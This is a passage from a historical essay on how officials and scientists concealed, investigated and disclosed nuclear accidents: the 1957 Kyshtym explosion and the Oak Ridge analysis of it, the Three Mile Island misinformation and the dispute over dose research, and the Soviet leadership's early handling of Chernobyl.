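Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in a November 1976 *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists. Sir John Hill of the UK Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the claim as science fiction. The next month Lev Tumerman, a biophysicist who had emigrated to Israel, described driving from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk in about 1960. He passed a road sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and he saw no villages or herds, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) cites later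 correspondence with Tumerman, who said that he had seen the empty land himself but had only heard about the explosion from local people.

Medvedev needed better evidence than this. He guessed that Soviet biologists would have used such an unusual place to study radioactivity, so he searched their published work and found the evidence there. In October 1977 he took his case to Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory in Tennessee, where John Trabalka, Dean Eyman, Stanley Auerbach and others checked it against at least 115 Soviet articles. Auerbach explained the results to American regulators in May 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the transcript as *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), which also reprints the group's first article.

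The Soviet authors did not mention an accident. They described land contaminated as an experiment or given a single treatment, and only one of them named the province. But the Oak Ridge group doubted that anyone would run such an experiment. Some plots had up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, or about 126 million becquerels. That is nearly enough to harm the plants and animals, and researchers tracing strontium through a food chain avoid harming them because sick animals spoil the results. The contamination was also patchy, even within a plot 100 metres square, where an experimenter would have spread it evenly.

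Researchers could infer from the animal samples that the contaminated area was large. One team had collected 21 deer. Because deer range widely and scientists normally sample a herd without wiping it out, Medvedev estimated that the contaminated land covered at least 260 square kilometres. Auerbach's group thought the method sound but noted that the real area might be ten times smaller if the hunters had shot every deer. They cautiously set a minimum of 25 square kilometres, still far larger than any known experimental site. The Soviet ecologist Il'enko had also taken more than a quarter of a tonne of pike from one lake in seven months, including three fish of 10 to 12 kilograms. Only a large lake could support so many big predators, and the group estimated its area at 10 to 20 square kilometres. Two other contaminated lakes covered 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres.

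To find the place, the group listed the trees, animals, soils and lakes in the papers and compared them with Soviet surveys of where each occurred. Auerbach told the regulators that only one area in Russia, in Chelyabinsk Province, had that combination. Il'enko had worked on his lake in 1969 and 1970, when its strontium had been decaying for 12 or 13 years, so the contamination dated from about 1957.

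The best evidence was the ratio of strontium-90 to caesium-137. Fission produces the two in about equal activity, and because their half-lives are nearly the same, they stay about equal for decades. Fallout from a bomb, debris from a reactor and untreated waste should all contain both. On the contaminated land, strontium was more than a hundred times as active as caesium, so a chemical plant must have removed the caesium first. The group suggested that a process hotter than about 400 °C had boiled the caesium off, or that the plant had extracted it deliberately, perhaps to make radiation sources for sterilising food.

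Another radionuclide, cerium-144, showed the age of the waste. It decays much faster than strontium, so the ratio of cerium to strontium falls as the waste ages. In ordinary waste, cerium is about 14 times as active as strontium after 350 days, 10 times after 500 days, 6 times after 700 days, and less than half as active after five years. In one of the lake studies, the initial ratio was about ten to one, so the waste was one to two years old when it escaped.

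This corrected Medvedev, who had blamed old waste in a long-term burial site. He had also made the serious mistake of assuming that strontium from the whole surrounding district had drained into Il'enko's lake and stayed there, which led him to an estimate of a billion curies. Auerbach pointed out that this was more than the Americans had in the waste tanks at Hanford, their main plutonium plant, after about 25 years of operation, and that the Soviet Union did not have enough reactors in 1957 to have produced it.

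In spring 1979 the group still could not rule out years of careless dumping in rivers, and called the accident only the most credible explanation. A longer report that December, *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979), described the CIA documents then available as "extensively edited and unevaluated" and relied chiefly on the Soviet journals. By July 1980, the group's paper in *Science*, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980), treated the accident as all but confirmed. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes the group's conclusion that the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of high-level waste from making plutonium for weapons.

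### How close they came

| | Oak Ridge, 1979 and 1980 | Soviet and Russian accounts, from 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Winter of 1957 to 1958 | 29 September 1957 |
| Place | Within 50 km of Kasli | Mayak, near Kasli and Kyshtym |
| Cause | Chemical explosion of high-level waste | Explosion of nitrate and acetate salts in a waste tank |
| Age of the waste | One to two years | About one year |
| Caesium | Removed before the release | Extracted before the release |
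| Heavily contaminated area | At least 25 to 100 km² | A strip 105 km long and 8 to 9 km wide |
| Total area | Possibly more than 1,000 km² | 15,000 to 23,000 km², much of it lightly contaminated |

The group's estimates of the contaminated areas were too small, as it had warned they might be, because scientists had not sampled the whole strip. Almost everything else it concluded was right, and its findings about the age of the waste and the missing caesium are especially impressive because nobody could have learned them from rumour.

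The strontium estimate is harder to judge. Auerbach's group estimated that Il'enko's lake held 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies, and did not offer this as a figure for the whole accident. Il'enko had measured 0.2 microcuries per litre of water. At that concentration, a layer one metre deep over 20 square kilometres, or 20 billion litres, would hold 4,000 curies. The group reckoned that mud and living things might bring the total to about twenty times the amount in the water, or 80,000 curies per metre of depth. A lake between one and twelve metres deep would then give roughly the range they stated.

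The later disclosures make this estimate look high. The 2 million curies in the cloud included every radionuclide, and strontium-90 makes up only about 3 or 4 per cent of the activity in year-old waste without caesium. The entire cloud would therefore have carried some 50,000 to 90,000 curies of strontium-90, less than the group's lowest figure for one lake. Either the estimate was too high, or the lake had another source. It may have been close enough to the tank to receive some of the heavier material, or the plant may have been discharging waste into it for years, a possibility that Auerbach raised with the regulators. Even so, his group's estimate was at least a thousand times lower than Medvedev's.

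### Two Los Alamos replies

The best-known objections came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. In a 1979 letter to *Science*, which Understanding Society quotes at length, Stratton, Stillman and two colleagues argued that a steam explosion in a tank was "most improbable", because engineers know exactly how much heat fission products give off and can design reliable cooling. They proposed that rain had brought down fallout from Soviet bomb tests on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island more than a thousand miles to the north. They also doubted that such a large event could have gone almost undiscussed for twenty years. They allowed that there might have been some release, but thought that Medvedev had grossly exaggerated it.

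Some of this was reasonable. Medvedev had exaggerated, and his figure of a billion curies was hard to believe. Engineers can keep waste cool, and the other tanks at Mayak presumably stayed cool. But this shows only that an explosion is avoidable. In the tank that exploded, the cooling had broken down, and the staff had trusted a bad calculation. The fallout theory had a worse problem, because bomb fallout contains about as much caesium as strontium, and the Oak Ridge group had already reported in print that year that the caesium was missing.

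The Department of Energy requested the longer reply, which came in January 1982 from Diane Soran and Danny Stillman, one of the letter's signatories. They accepted that an area east of Kyshtym was contaminated, but denied that a waste accident had caused it and blamed years of Soviet carelessness.

Soran and Stillman used what was known about Hanford to fill gaps in what was known about the Soviet plant. The Americans had published a general account of their bomb project in 1945, Soviet spies had probably learned more, and construction at Kyshtym had started in 1947, when Hanford was the state of the art. Hanford's reactors drew water from the Columbia River and returned it. If the Soviet reactors did the same with the Techa, the result would be much worse, because the Columbia carries about 121,000 cubic feet of water a second and they estimated the Techa's flow at only 95 to 130. They also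 had a description of a chimney 150 metres high that gave off yellowish smoke and had killed the grass and trees for 15 to 20 kilometres around. They thought acid rain from this smoke could explain the dead land Tumerman had seen. The authorities, they supposed, would have moved the villagers away from the poisoned river and burned their houses to stop them from coming back.

Soran and Stillman were right about the Techa, and right that dumping had begun long before 1957. Their comparison with Hanford failed on waste storage. Hanford kept its waste in tanks, so the same method should have led them to tanks at Kyshtym. Instead they decided that Stalin's scientists, in a hurry and indifferent to the public, had probably poured the waste into a dry lake bed. They described how the pond might have dried out, leaving ammonium nitrate mixed with a flammable solvent, which could have exploded and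 scattered contaminated clay over a vast area. They conceded that this would be a chemical explosion involving nuclear waste. This account was very close to the truth, but in their conclusion they asked whether there had been a "disastrous nuclear detonation" in buried waste, and answered "Hardly". Medvedev had described waste that overheated and erupted like a volcano, which does not require a nuclear detonation.

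The two replies depended on opposite views of Soviet engineers. The 1979 letter assumed that they were too competent to let a waste tank overheat, and the 1982 report assumed that they had been too careless to use tanks at all. The engineers had actually built cooled steel tanks and then failed to maintain one. Neither view could explain the missing caesium. Soran and Stillman did not discuss it, and the drying pond they proposed should have left strontium and caesium salts together.

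### The argument about American waste

Americans were then arguing about where to put their nuclear waste, and both sides saw that a waste explosion in the Urals would affect their case. Soran and Stillman wrote that the allegations "bear heavily on the whole question of nuclear waste disposal in the US". In December 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible, had asked the Department of Energy whether bad waste management had caused the Soviet accident and how American practice compared. The department's reply is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file of papers on the accident. Dale Myers, an under-secretary, told Udall that the CIA's reports gave no basis for blaming waste, and that the department's safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded.

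The department ran Hanford's tanks, so it had an interest in the answer, and it then commissioned a report that supported that interest. This is a good reason to read the Los Alamos report carefully, but it does not prove that anyone wrote it in bad faith. Oak Ridge belonged to the same department, and its scientists reached the opposite conclusion and published it. They also told the regulators in 1979 that nitrate waste mixed with solvent might explode, so the department could have learned that such an accident was conceivable by asking its own laboratory.

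### What the CIA had on file

In November 1977 the CIA released 14 documents on the accident, some with deletions, to Critical Mass, a citizens' group that campaigned on nuclear power. Three of the 14 were press items. The CIA withheld 15 more documents. Its covering letter, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept, gives the legal grounds: most of the withheld material was classified or would reveal intelligence sources and methods, and some would invade people's privacy.

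The oldest report in the batch dates from May 1958, less than eight months after the explosion. Soviet visitors to the Brussels world fair had independently said that people all over the USSR knew of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk Province, and that it had probably killed scores of people. A report of March 1959 described an accident at the "Kasli atomic plant" in the winter of 1957. Shops in Kamensk-Uralsky had closed as a precaution, and two days later people queued in the street to buy food from trucks. They were frightened by rumours of mysterious diseases, and angry that a few leading citizens wore small radiation counters that nobody else could get. Word came in August 1959 of contaminated soil and resettled villages. In February 1961 the agency circulated an informant's account of villages burned down and people allowed to take only the clothes they were wearing.

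So the CIA knew within two years that there had been a serious radiation accident in roughly the right place. It is much less clear whether it knew what had exploded. Its informants disagreed about the date (one put the explosion in 1961), and the 1961 report says the source could not tell whether the blast was nuclear or chemical. Medvedev's first article placed the accident more than 300 kilometres too far west. When it came out, the CIA's photographic analysts searched that area for a waste site and found nothing. Rabl writes that informants and spy photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960. The released papers do not support that claim, although the 15 withheld ones might.

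The usual charge is that the CIA kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. Rabl repeats it, adding that the agency wanted to avoid questions about Hanford, but he cites no document as evidence of the motive. Richard Pollock, the director of Critical Mass, wanted the rest of the papers and planned to sue, according to a newspaper report of the time, *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. A CIA spokesman told reporters that the documents would have to stand on their own two feet.

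The best evidence for the charge is an October 1978 memo to the CIA's director, published as *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). The director's panel of nuclear advisers had suggested releasing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories in the press. The memo's writer advised against it because Americans were intensely debating nuclear power and waste, and the CIA could "get caught in the middle". The politics of nuclear power did therefore affect a decision about disclosure. But the memo shows that the agency wanted to stay out of trouble, and the account it held back would have reassured the industry. The writer also called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". If the CIA's specialists still believed that in 1978, they can hardly have spent twenty years hiding a waste explosion to protect Hanford.

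There is no evidence that the CIA had a commercial motive when it first classified the reports in 1958 and 1959. Intelligence services routinely classify what informants tell them, and a traveller who had talked about a secret plant in the Urals was in danger if Moscow could identify him. Routine is a weaker reason for keeping the substance secret for nearly twenty years, since the CIA could have described a contaminated district without describing its sources. The most likely explanation is habit, with some political caution added after 1976.

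### The admission of 1989

Soviet officials continued to deny knowledge of the explosion when asked. An American team that visited the USSR to discuss nuclear safety in 1978 raised the matter several times and showed its hosts a *New York Times* article. The hosts, who may have been telling the truth, said that they knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful power stations.

Soviet officials did not admit the accident until June 1989, when Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister in the department that ran the weapons plants, told a news conference that a chemical explosion in a waste tank in September 1957 had led the authorities to urgently evacuate more than 10,000 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the news agency Tass reported that there had been no casualties and that the government had kept the accident secret because it happened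 at a military plant.

Mayak was a real military secret in 1957, and an enemy could have learned something about how the Soviet Union made plutonium from a full account of the explosion. But American intelligence had reports of the plant and the accident within two years, so after about 1959 the secrecy mostly kept information from Soviet citizens. Officials could have warned farmers about strontium in their wells without describing the plant.

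The claim of "no casualties" was also too simple, though it was closer to the truth than the hundreds of deaths that Medvedev and Tumerman had heard about. Akleyev and colleagues, quoted by Understanding Society, found that over thirty years the exposed people died of leukaemia no more often than unexposed people. Of 1,426 solid cancers among the exposed, the researchers attributed about 27, or 1.9 per cent, to radiation from the accident. In the most heavily exposed groups the share was more than 17 per cent. Soviet doctors compiled the records behind these figures in secret, so outsiders could not check them at the time. But a government trying to hide harm would have had little reason to keep following the patients.

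### Research that could not circulate

Medvedev told the Oak Ridge group that the explosion had in a way rescued Soviet radiation biology. Before it, the government had little regard for geneticists because it favoured Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. The accident frightened officials into taking radiation seriously, and researchers got money and a contaminated landscape to study, which explains why so many papers appeared in the 1960s. These papers were in effect a partial release, because they included measurements but omitted the source of the radioactivity.

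Secrecy did more harm in medicine. *Maiak 1957 and its aftermath* (2018), a study based on Soviet archives, describes how the state founded research institutes in response to contamination around its weapons plants and in 1958 set up Radiological Groups to enforce safety rules. The groups lacked trained people and equipment. New schools began to train specialists, but all radiation research was secret, and scientists who knew what the fallout had done often could not tell the people who needed to know. According to the study, the consequences were most obvious at Chernobyl.

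Some of the withheld knowledge was useful. According to Johnston's Archive, the authorities took 1,060 square kilometres out of farming in 1958, and by 1978 they had ploughed the contaminated topsoil under and returned all but 220 square kilometres to use. No other country had tried this on such a scale. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, in their 1980 paper, appealed to Soviet scientists to share what they had learned. Nikipelov and his colleagues published a detailed account in a Soviet journal in 1989, three years after Chernobyl contaminated a much larger area of farmland.

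## Three Mile Island, 1979: confusion, and a court order on dose research

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, happened in a country with a free press. Reporters arrived within hours, and President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission that published its findings seven months later. The case is useful to compare with Windscale and the Urals because the public again got false and late information, even though nobody could have kept the accident secret. A dispute over whether the radiation had made people ill lasted more than twenty years, and during it a federal court restricted what some scientists could estimate.

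### A valve that stuck open

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a relief valve in its cooling system had opened and then stuck, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut. Another instrument's reading led them to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The water around the top of the core boiled away, and about half the fuel melted. Nobody knew how much had melted until clean-up crews got cameras and probes into the reactor years later.

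The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. Some of it burned inside the containment building that afternoon, causing a brief jump in pressure. Hydrogen also collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel, which mattered more to the public.

### Five days of statements

On Wednesday morning, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, relying on information from the utility, Metropolitan Edison, told reporters that everything was under control. By late afternoon he told them that the company had given out conflicting information. On Thursday an official of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that the danger to people off the site was over. That evening, a sample of cooling water showed that the fuel was in far worse condition than the NRC had thought.

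On Friday, the NRC instead overestimated the radiation at ground level. A helicopter crew measured 12 millisieverts an hour directly above the plant's vent stack. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. The governor first told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Many others left too, bringing the total to about 144,000 people, according to Temple University.

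By Saturday the NRC feared that the hydrogen bubble would explode. Hydrogen needs oxygen to burn, and some NRC staff calculated that radiation was splitting the cooling water and adding oxygen to the bubble. They had overlooked the hydrogen already dissolved in the water, which recombines with the oxygen about as fast as the oxygen forms. News agencies carried the warning on Saturday night, and by Sunday afternoon the NRC's engineers had recognised the error.

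Carter had meanwhile sent an NRC official, Harold Denton, to the plant. From Saturday Denton gave the technical briefings and the utility stopped giving its own. Having a single spokesman reduced the contradictions but left reporters with fewer ways to check what he told them.

### "Cover-up" and minimising

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found no systematic attempt at a "cover-up" and blamed most of the misinformation on confusion, disagreement among officials, scientific errors and poor preparation. Some of the people briefing the press did not understand the plant and had no access to anyone who did. Those who understood it spoke in jargon that many reporters lacked the background to follow, and some stories about radiation were too garbled to be useful as a result. The commission's task force on the public's right to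 information found more reassuring statements than alarming ones in the coverage.

But the report did not clear the utility. The Kemeny Commission found that the company tried to minimise the accident on the first day "in spite of substantial evidence that it was serious". It also noted that the public never got the full estimate of the damage to the core. These findings are compatible only if "systematic" means a common plan to hide the accident. One company played down bad news for a day, but there was no such plan. The NRC's errors support this reading. Officials hiding an accident would err towards reassurance, but the NRC's worst mistakes, on Friday and Saturday, made the danger look greater than it was.

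Investigators continued to disagree about what the managers had understood on the first day. NRC investigators reported in January 1981 that the managers had not intentionally withheld information, and one of the investigators repeated that conclusion in a memorandum a year later. Critics found the investigation deficient. Staff of Morris Udall's House committee, which had earlier asked about the Urals explosion, concluded that the managers had failed to pass on facts they knew to be serious. Both sides accept that the state and the NRC did not get the information when they needed it.

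### The conditions on the Fund's money

Residents and businesses sued and reached a settlement in February 1981. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, lists $20 million for more than 15,000 claims and another $5 million for a Public Health Fund. The TMI Public Health Fund (1984) described its task as research and education to settle outstanding questions about the accident. Federal district judge Sylvia Rambo supervised the fund.

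*Three Mile Island*, a 1985 article in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*, reports that the plaintiffs' chief trial lawyer administered the Fund and that some people doubted its neutrality. The article calls National Audubon Society physicist Jan Beyea's review of the official dose estimates the most controversial recent study. The nuclear industry's insurers, known as the Pools, wanted a say in the research, probably because they could expect studies run by an opposing lawyer to be used against them in court.

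Rambo issued the order on 15 December 1986, and Eddleman's *UNC Research Links Three Mile Island Radiation and Cancer* quotes it at some length. It barred the investigator from making "upper limit or worst case estimates" of how much radioactivity had escaped or what doses people had received, unless such an estimate would predict fewer than 0.01 health effects, in which case the investigator could use it to save time and money. The investigator also had to show the results to the insurers' lawyers during review and try in good faith to resolve any objection to their scientific merit. *A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, by Wing, Richardson and colleagues, quotes a further condition, that a technical analyst chosen by those lawyers must "concur on the nature and scope" of the dose projects. Both sources are critical of the order, but where they quote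 the same passages, the wording matches.

The exception has an innocent use. If even a deliberately exaggerated estimate for one minor food predicts a hundredth of a case, nobody needs to spend money refining it. But the exception could hardly have applied to the accident as a whole. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives the official average dose to residents within 80 kilometres as 0.015 millisieverts. If each of the 160,000 people within ten miles received that dose, and the risk of fatal cancer is about 5 per cent per sievert, the predicted toll is 0.12 deaths, twelve times the threshold. The order therefore allowed worst-case estimates only when they showed that a source of exposure was trivial.

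Beyond Nuclear's *High radiation exposure rates from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident were* (2019), a press release from an anti-nuclear group, calls this a "research gag order" that kept actual doses from the public. The quoted passages impose narrower restrictions. They limit the kind of estimate researchers could make with the Fund's money and give the insurers an early look, but they do not forbid anyone to publish a best estimate or to report more cancer where the dose was higher.

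### One set of cancer records, two conclusions

Residents had reported reddened skin, hair loss, vomiting and a metallic taste, and a local survey had found clusters of cancer deaths. The Fund paid a team at Columbia University, led by Maureen Hatch and including Beyea, to see whether cancer had risen where the plumes had gone. The team divided the land within ten miles of the plant into 69 tracts. It collected records from 19 hospitals for 1975 to 1985, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. The team calculated a relative dose for each tract, from 0 to 1,665 units, using the weather, the terrain and readings from the monitors that had mostly stayed on scale. The units had no fixed value in sieverts.

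Hatch's team published its results in 1990. It found more lung cancer downwind, about 30 per cent more by Endeavors' account, and some other positive associations. It did not consider these convincing evidence of a radiation effect, because the doses seemed far too low and the time since the accident too short.

Steve Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, and three colleagues got the data from the Fund and reanalysed them. They removed duplicate records, dropped 1975 because that year's count was incomplete, and adjusted each tract's later cancer rate for its rate before the accident. In their model, the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with dose. The table gives their estimates for 1981 to 1985, adjusted for age, sex and earlier cancer rates. The 90 per cent limits are calculated from their standard errors, and the last column gives their model's result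 for a tract at 1,000 units.

| Cancer | Rise per dose unit | 90% limits | Rate at 1,000 units compared with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 0.020% | 0.000% to 0.040% | 1.2 times |
| Lung cancer | 0.082% | 0.029% to 0.135% | 2.3 times |
| Leukaemia | 0.116% | 0.006% to 0.226% | 3.2 times |

At the 95 per cent limits more usual in medicine, only the lung cancer result in the table clearly differs from zero. When Wing and colleagues adjust for income, education and population density, the result for all cancers rises to 0.034 per cent per unit and also clearly differs from zero. The adjusted model predicted about 75 cancers in the tracts at 800 units or more, which had 112, and about 93 in the tracts at zero, which had 62.

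Hatch, Susser and Beyea (1997) replied in the same issue of the journal as the reanalysis, in *Comments on "A reevaluation of cancer incidence near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant"*. They pointed out that when Wing's group repeated the original calculations, it got the same figures "within rounding error", and said the reanalysis offered a new interpretation but no new findings. They saw no reason to drop 1975, since nothing suggested that the missing cases came from particular tracts. They also objected that Wing's group had chosen its cancers after the first results were known without widening its margins of error to allow for this. The last objection is strong, because a gradient that barely clears the 90 per cent limits could easily disappear with wider margins.

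The dispute over whether to include 1975 affects how to interpret the lung cancer results. With that year included, the downwind tracts already had more lung cancer before the accident, which suggested that people there smoked more. Wing and colleagues left it out and found no earlier excess. Neither team had records of who smoked, so they could not check this explanation directly.

The main disagreement was about dose. The Columbia team assumed that people within five miles received 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts. In *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* (2010), Wing and others calculated that such doses should multiply the cancer rate by less than 1.0005. That is fewer than one extra case for every 2,000 expected, too few for any study to detect. The excess in the high-dose tracts was about 50 percent, roughly a thousand times larger. If the official doses were right, the excess must have had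 another cause, but Wing and colleagues concluded that the doses were probably wrong.

Wing's group had some outside support from a Russian chromosome study, which put the doses of people with symptoms at 600 to 900 milligrays. But Hatch and colleagues noted that it covered only 29 people, all chosen because they had reported symptoms. Hatch's group had thought unmonitored releases possible, and said that they changed their minds only when they analysed readings from dosimeters outside the plant, small crystal detectors that need no power. Those readings were a better reason to trust low dose estimates than the official reports were. A narrow plume could have passed between the detectors, as Wing's group suspected, but it would also have had to expose enough people to raise cancer rates across whole tracts.

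Nobody can measure the release anymore. According to *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry indicating nearly 1,000 mSv* (2020), which itself argues that the evidence of harm should be considered, the plant released mainly xenon-133. This gas barely reacts with anything and has a half-life of about five days, so it left nothing in the soil like the iodine-129 that scientists later measured around Fukushima.

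Later studies have mostly supported the official view. The state health department had registered more than 93 per cent of the people within five miles, according to *Cancer incidence among residents of the Three Mile Island accident area*, which gave researchers a defined population to follow. The Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* (2002) summarises a University of Pittsburgh study of 32,100 of these residents, which found no significant difference in overall cancer deaths between them and the general population. Some studies found small increases in lung cancer and leukaemia. Wing cautioned in a press release from NIEHS, the federal institute that published the journal, that the reanalysis "doesn't prove by itself" that people had received high doses.

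### What the order could have changed

The order could not have produced or hidden the cancer gradient. If every tract had received a hundred times the official dose, each unit on the Columbia scale would stand for a hundred times more radiation, but a tract at 800 units would still have had twice the dose of a tract at 400, and the analysis would have found the same pattern of cancers. The order also did not alter the hospital records or the dosimeter readings from 1979. It did not bind Wing's group, whose money came from the John Snow Institute, a non-profit, according to a news report quoted in *Harvey Wasserman Claims That TMI Caused Deaths*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights.

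Leaving out upper limits could have affected how the result was interpreted, which is where the two teams disagreed. An upper limit shows how high the doses could have been, given the failed instruments and the gaps between detectors. A careful upper limit of 2 millisieverts would have made Wing's explanation very hard to defend, while one of 200 would have made it harder for Hatch's team to set the association aside. Hatch and colleagues denied that the court had limited their exposure model, but confirmed that they had agreed not to calculate upper limits, which they considered unsuitable for an epidemiological study. They were right that a study comparing tracts needs the most likely dose for each. But readers also needed the upper limit to judge whether radiation could explain the result, and the Fund could have published it separately. The insurers' say over which dose projects went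 ahead may have mattered more, but its effects are harder to trace because projects that never start leave few records.

The order also put Rambo in an awkward position, because she was hearing the residents' injury claims too. Circuit Judge McKee wrote in a 1999 appeal opinion that Rambo's court had excluded most of the plaintiffs' expert testimony on dose, and that the defendants then argued the rest could not prove the plaintiffs' case. Rambo dismissed more than 2,000 claims in June 1996. Her reasons, according to the American Nuclear Society, included the Columbia team's finding that its modelled doses matched the dosimeter readings. She was therefore relying partly on research done under conditions she had set. The dosimeter comparison may well be sound, but the plaintiffs had good reason to want it from scientists whose work the insurers had not been entitled to review. The litigation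 ended in December 2002, according to The Vindicator's *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*.

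## Chernobyl, 1986: what the Soviet government told its public and foreign experts

In 1986 the Soviet government had still not admitted to the Urals explosion, and at first it said nothing about the accident at Chernobyl, a power station in northern Ukraine. But the wind carried fallout to Sweden within about a day, and Moscow announced the accident on the third day. Four months later, Soviet scientists gave a long account of it in Vienna to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Western experts considered the account frank, but it left out a fault in the reactor's control rods that Soviet specialists had discovered more than two years before the accident.

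### From the explosion to the first announcement

In the early hours of 26 April, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. At about 1:23, the reactor surged in power and exploded.

The first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party committee that governed the country, was badly wrong. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, summarises the report. In it, the energy ministry said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., that staff were cooling the core, and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, told colleagues that the reactor was undamaged, which he had heard from the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov.

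A commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, went to the site that day and found the situation far worse than the director had reported. The evacuation order came about 36 hours after the explosion, according to the news site Rappler (2021). Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, later wrote to the party leadership that the radiation levels in Pripyat had been clear within an hour. He said that nobody had an evacuation plan and that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. If he was right, the delay was mainly due to official paralysis, although the director's false report can only have lengthened it.

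At a Politburo session on 3 July (Politburo, 1986), Yuri Izrael, the head of the weather and monitoring service, said that he had informed Ukraine's government by 11:20 on the morning of the accident. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in Belarus, replied that his republic had received nothing. This was a serious failure to pass on data, because Belarus had some of the heaviest fallout, but the minutes do not show that anyone ordered the data withheld.

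The full Politburo discussed the accident on 28 April. According to the working minutes of the Politburo (1986), Dolgikh said that the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres, and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, added that it had reached Vilnius, in Lithuania, the day before. The head of the KGB reported that the population was calm, but that only a small circle of people knew. When Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked what to do with the information, Dolgikh answered that they had to finish containing the source of radiation. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and Yegor Ligachev, Alexander Yakovlev and Geidar Aliev supported him. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway.

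Andrei Gromyko, the head of state, was more cautious. He wanted wording that would not cause panic and suggested sending special information to the allied countries that bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. Nobody in the minutes argued for silence, and the members agreed to publish an announcement.

The Soviet leaders seem to have decided to announce the accident before they knew that anyone abroad had noticed it, although Sweden is often said to have forced the decision. No speaker in the minutes mentions Sweden, and Dobrynin talked about foreign detection as something still to come. The minutes are a working copy, however, so a remark about Sweden could be missing, and the Swedish alarm may have hurried the leaders. Swedish specialists did work out most of what had happened within two days, and *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020), a second volume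 of documents, reports that the CIA heard of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. Gorbachev confused the matter in July by asking why he had first heard about the cloud from the Swedes, even though his colleagues had described it to him on 28 April.

By the next morning the leaders had a much clearer picture. Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986) record Dolgikh's report that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed. The government told the public much less. Lauren Cassidy, who teaches German and Russian studies, quotes published Politburo papers in The New Daily's *Four decades after Chernobyl, secret files reveal extent of Soviet misinformation*. In them, Gorbachev proposed saying that the plant had been under renovation so that, he said, the accident would not reflect badly on Soviet reactors.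 This was close to the truth, since the staff had been shutting the reactor down for repairs, but no one had yet established whether the equipment was to blame. Ryzhkov suggested three press releases, one for Soviet citizens, one for the allies and one for the West.

Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. The government reported two deaths, which was correct for the first day, but an American intelligence memo in the National Security Archive collection called this figure "preposterous".

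Gorbachev first spoke about the accident on television on 14 May, eighteen days after it happened. He told viewers, most of whom had never heard of the earlier Urals explosion, that the country had for the first time really faced nuclear energy out of control (Gorbachev 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению*).

### Rods that could raise the power

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a type that has a graphite core, as the Windscale piles did, but uses water instead of air for cooling. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so the chain reaction speeds up and makes more steam.

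Physicists compare changes in reactivity with β, the small fraction of fission neutrons that are released after a delay. These late neutrons keep the chain reaction slow enough to control. If a change adds more than one β of reactivity, the chain reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. According to a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), the RBMK's designers had calculated that losing the cooling water would add up to 2β at first and then shut the reactor down. Later calculations showed an increase of about 5β and no shutdown.

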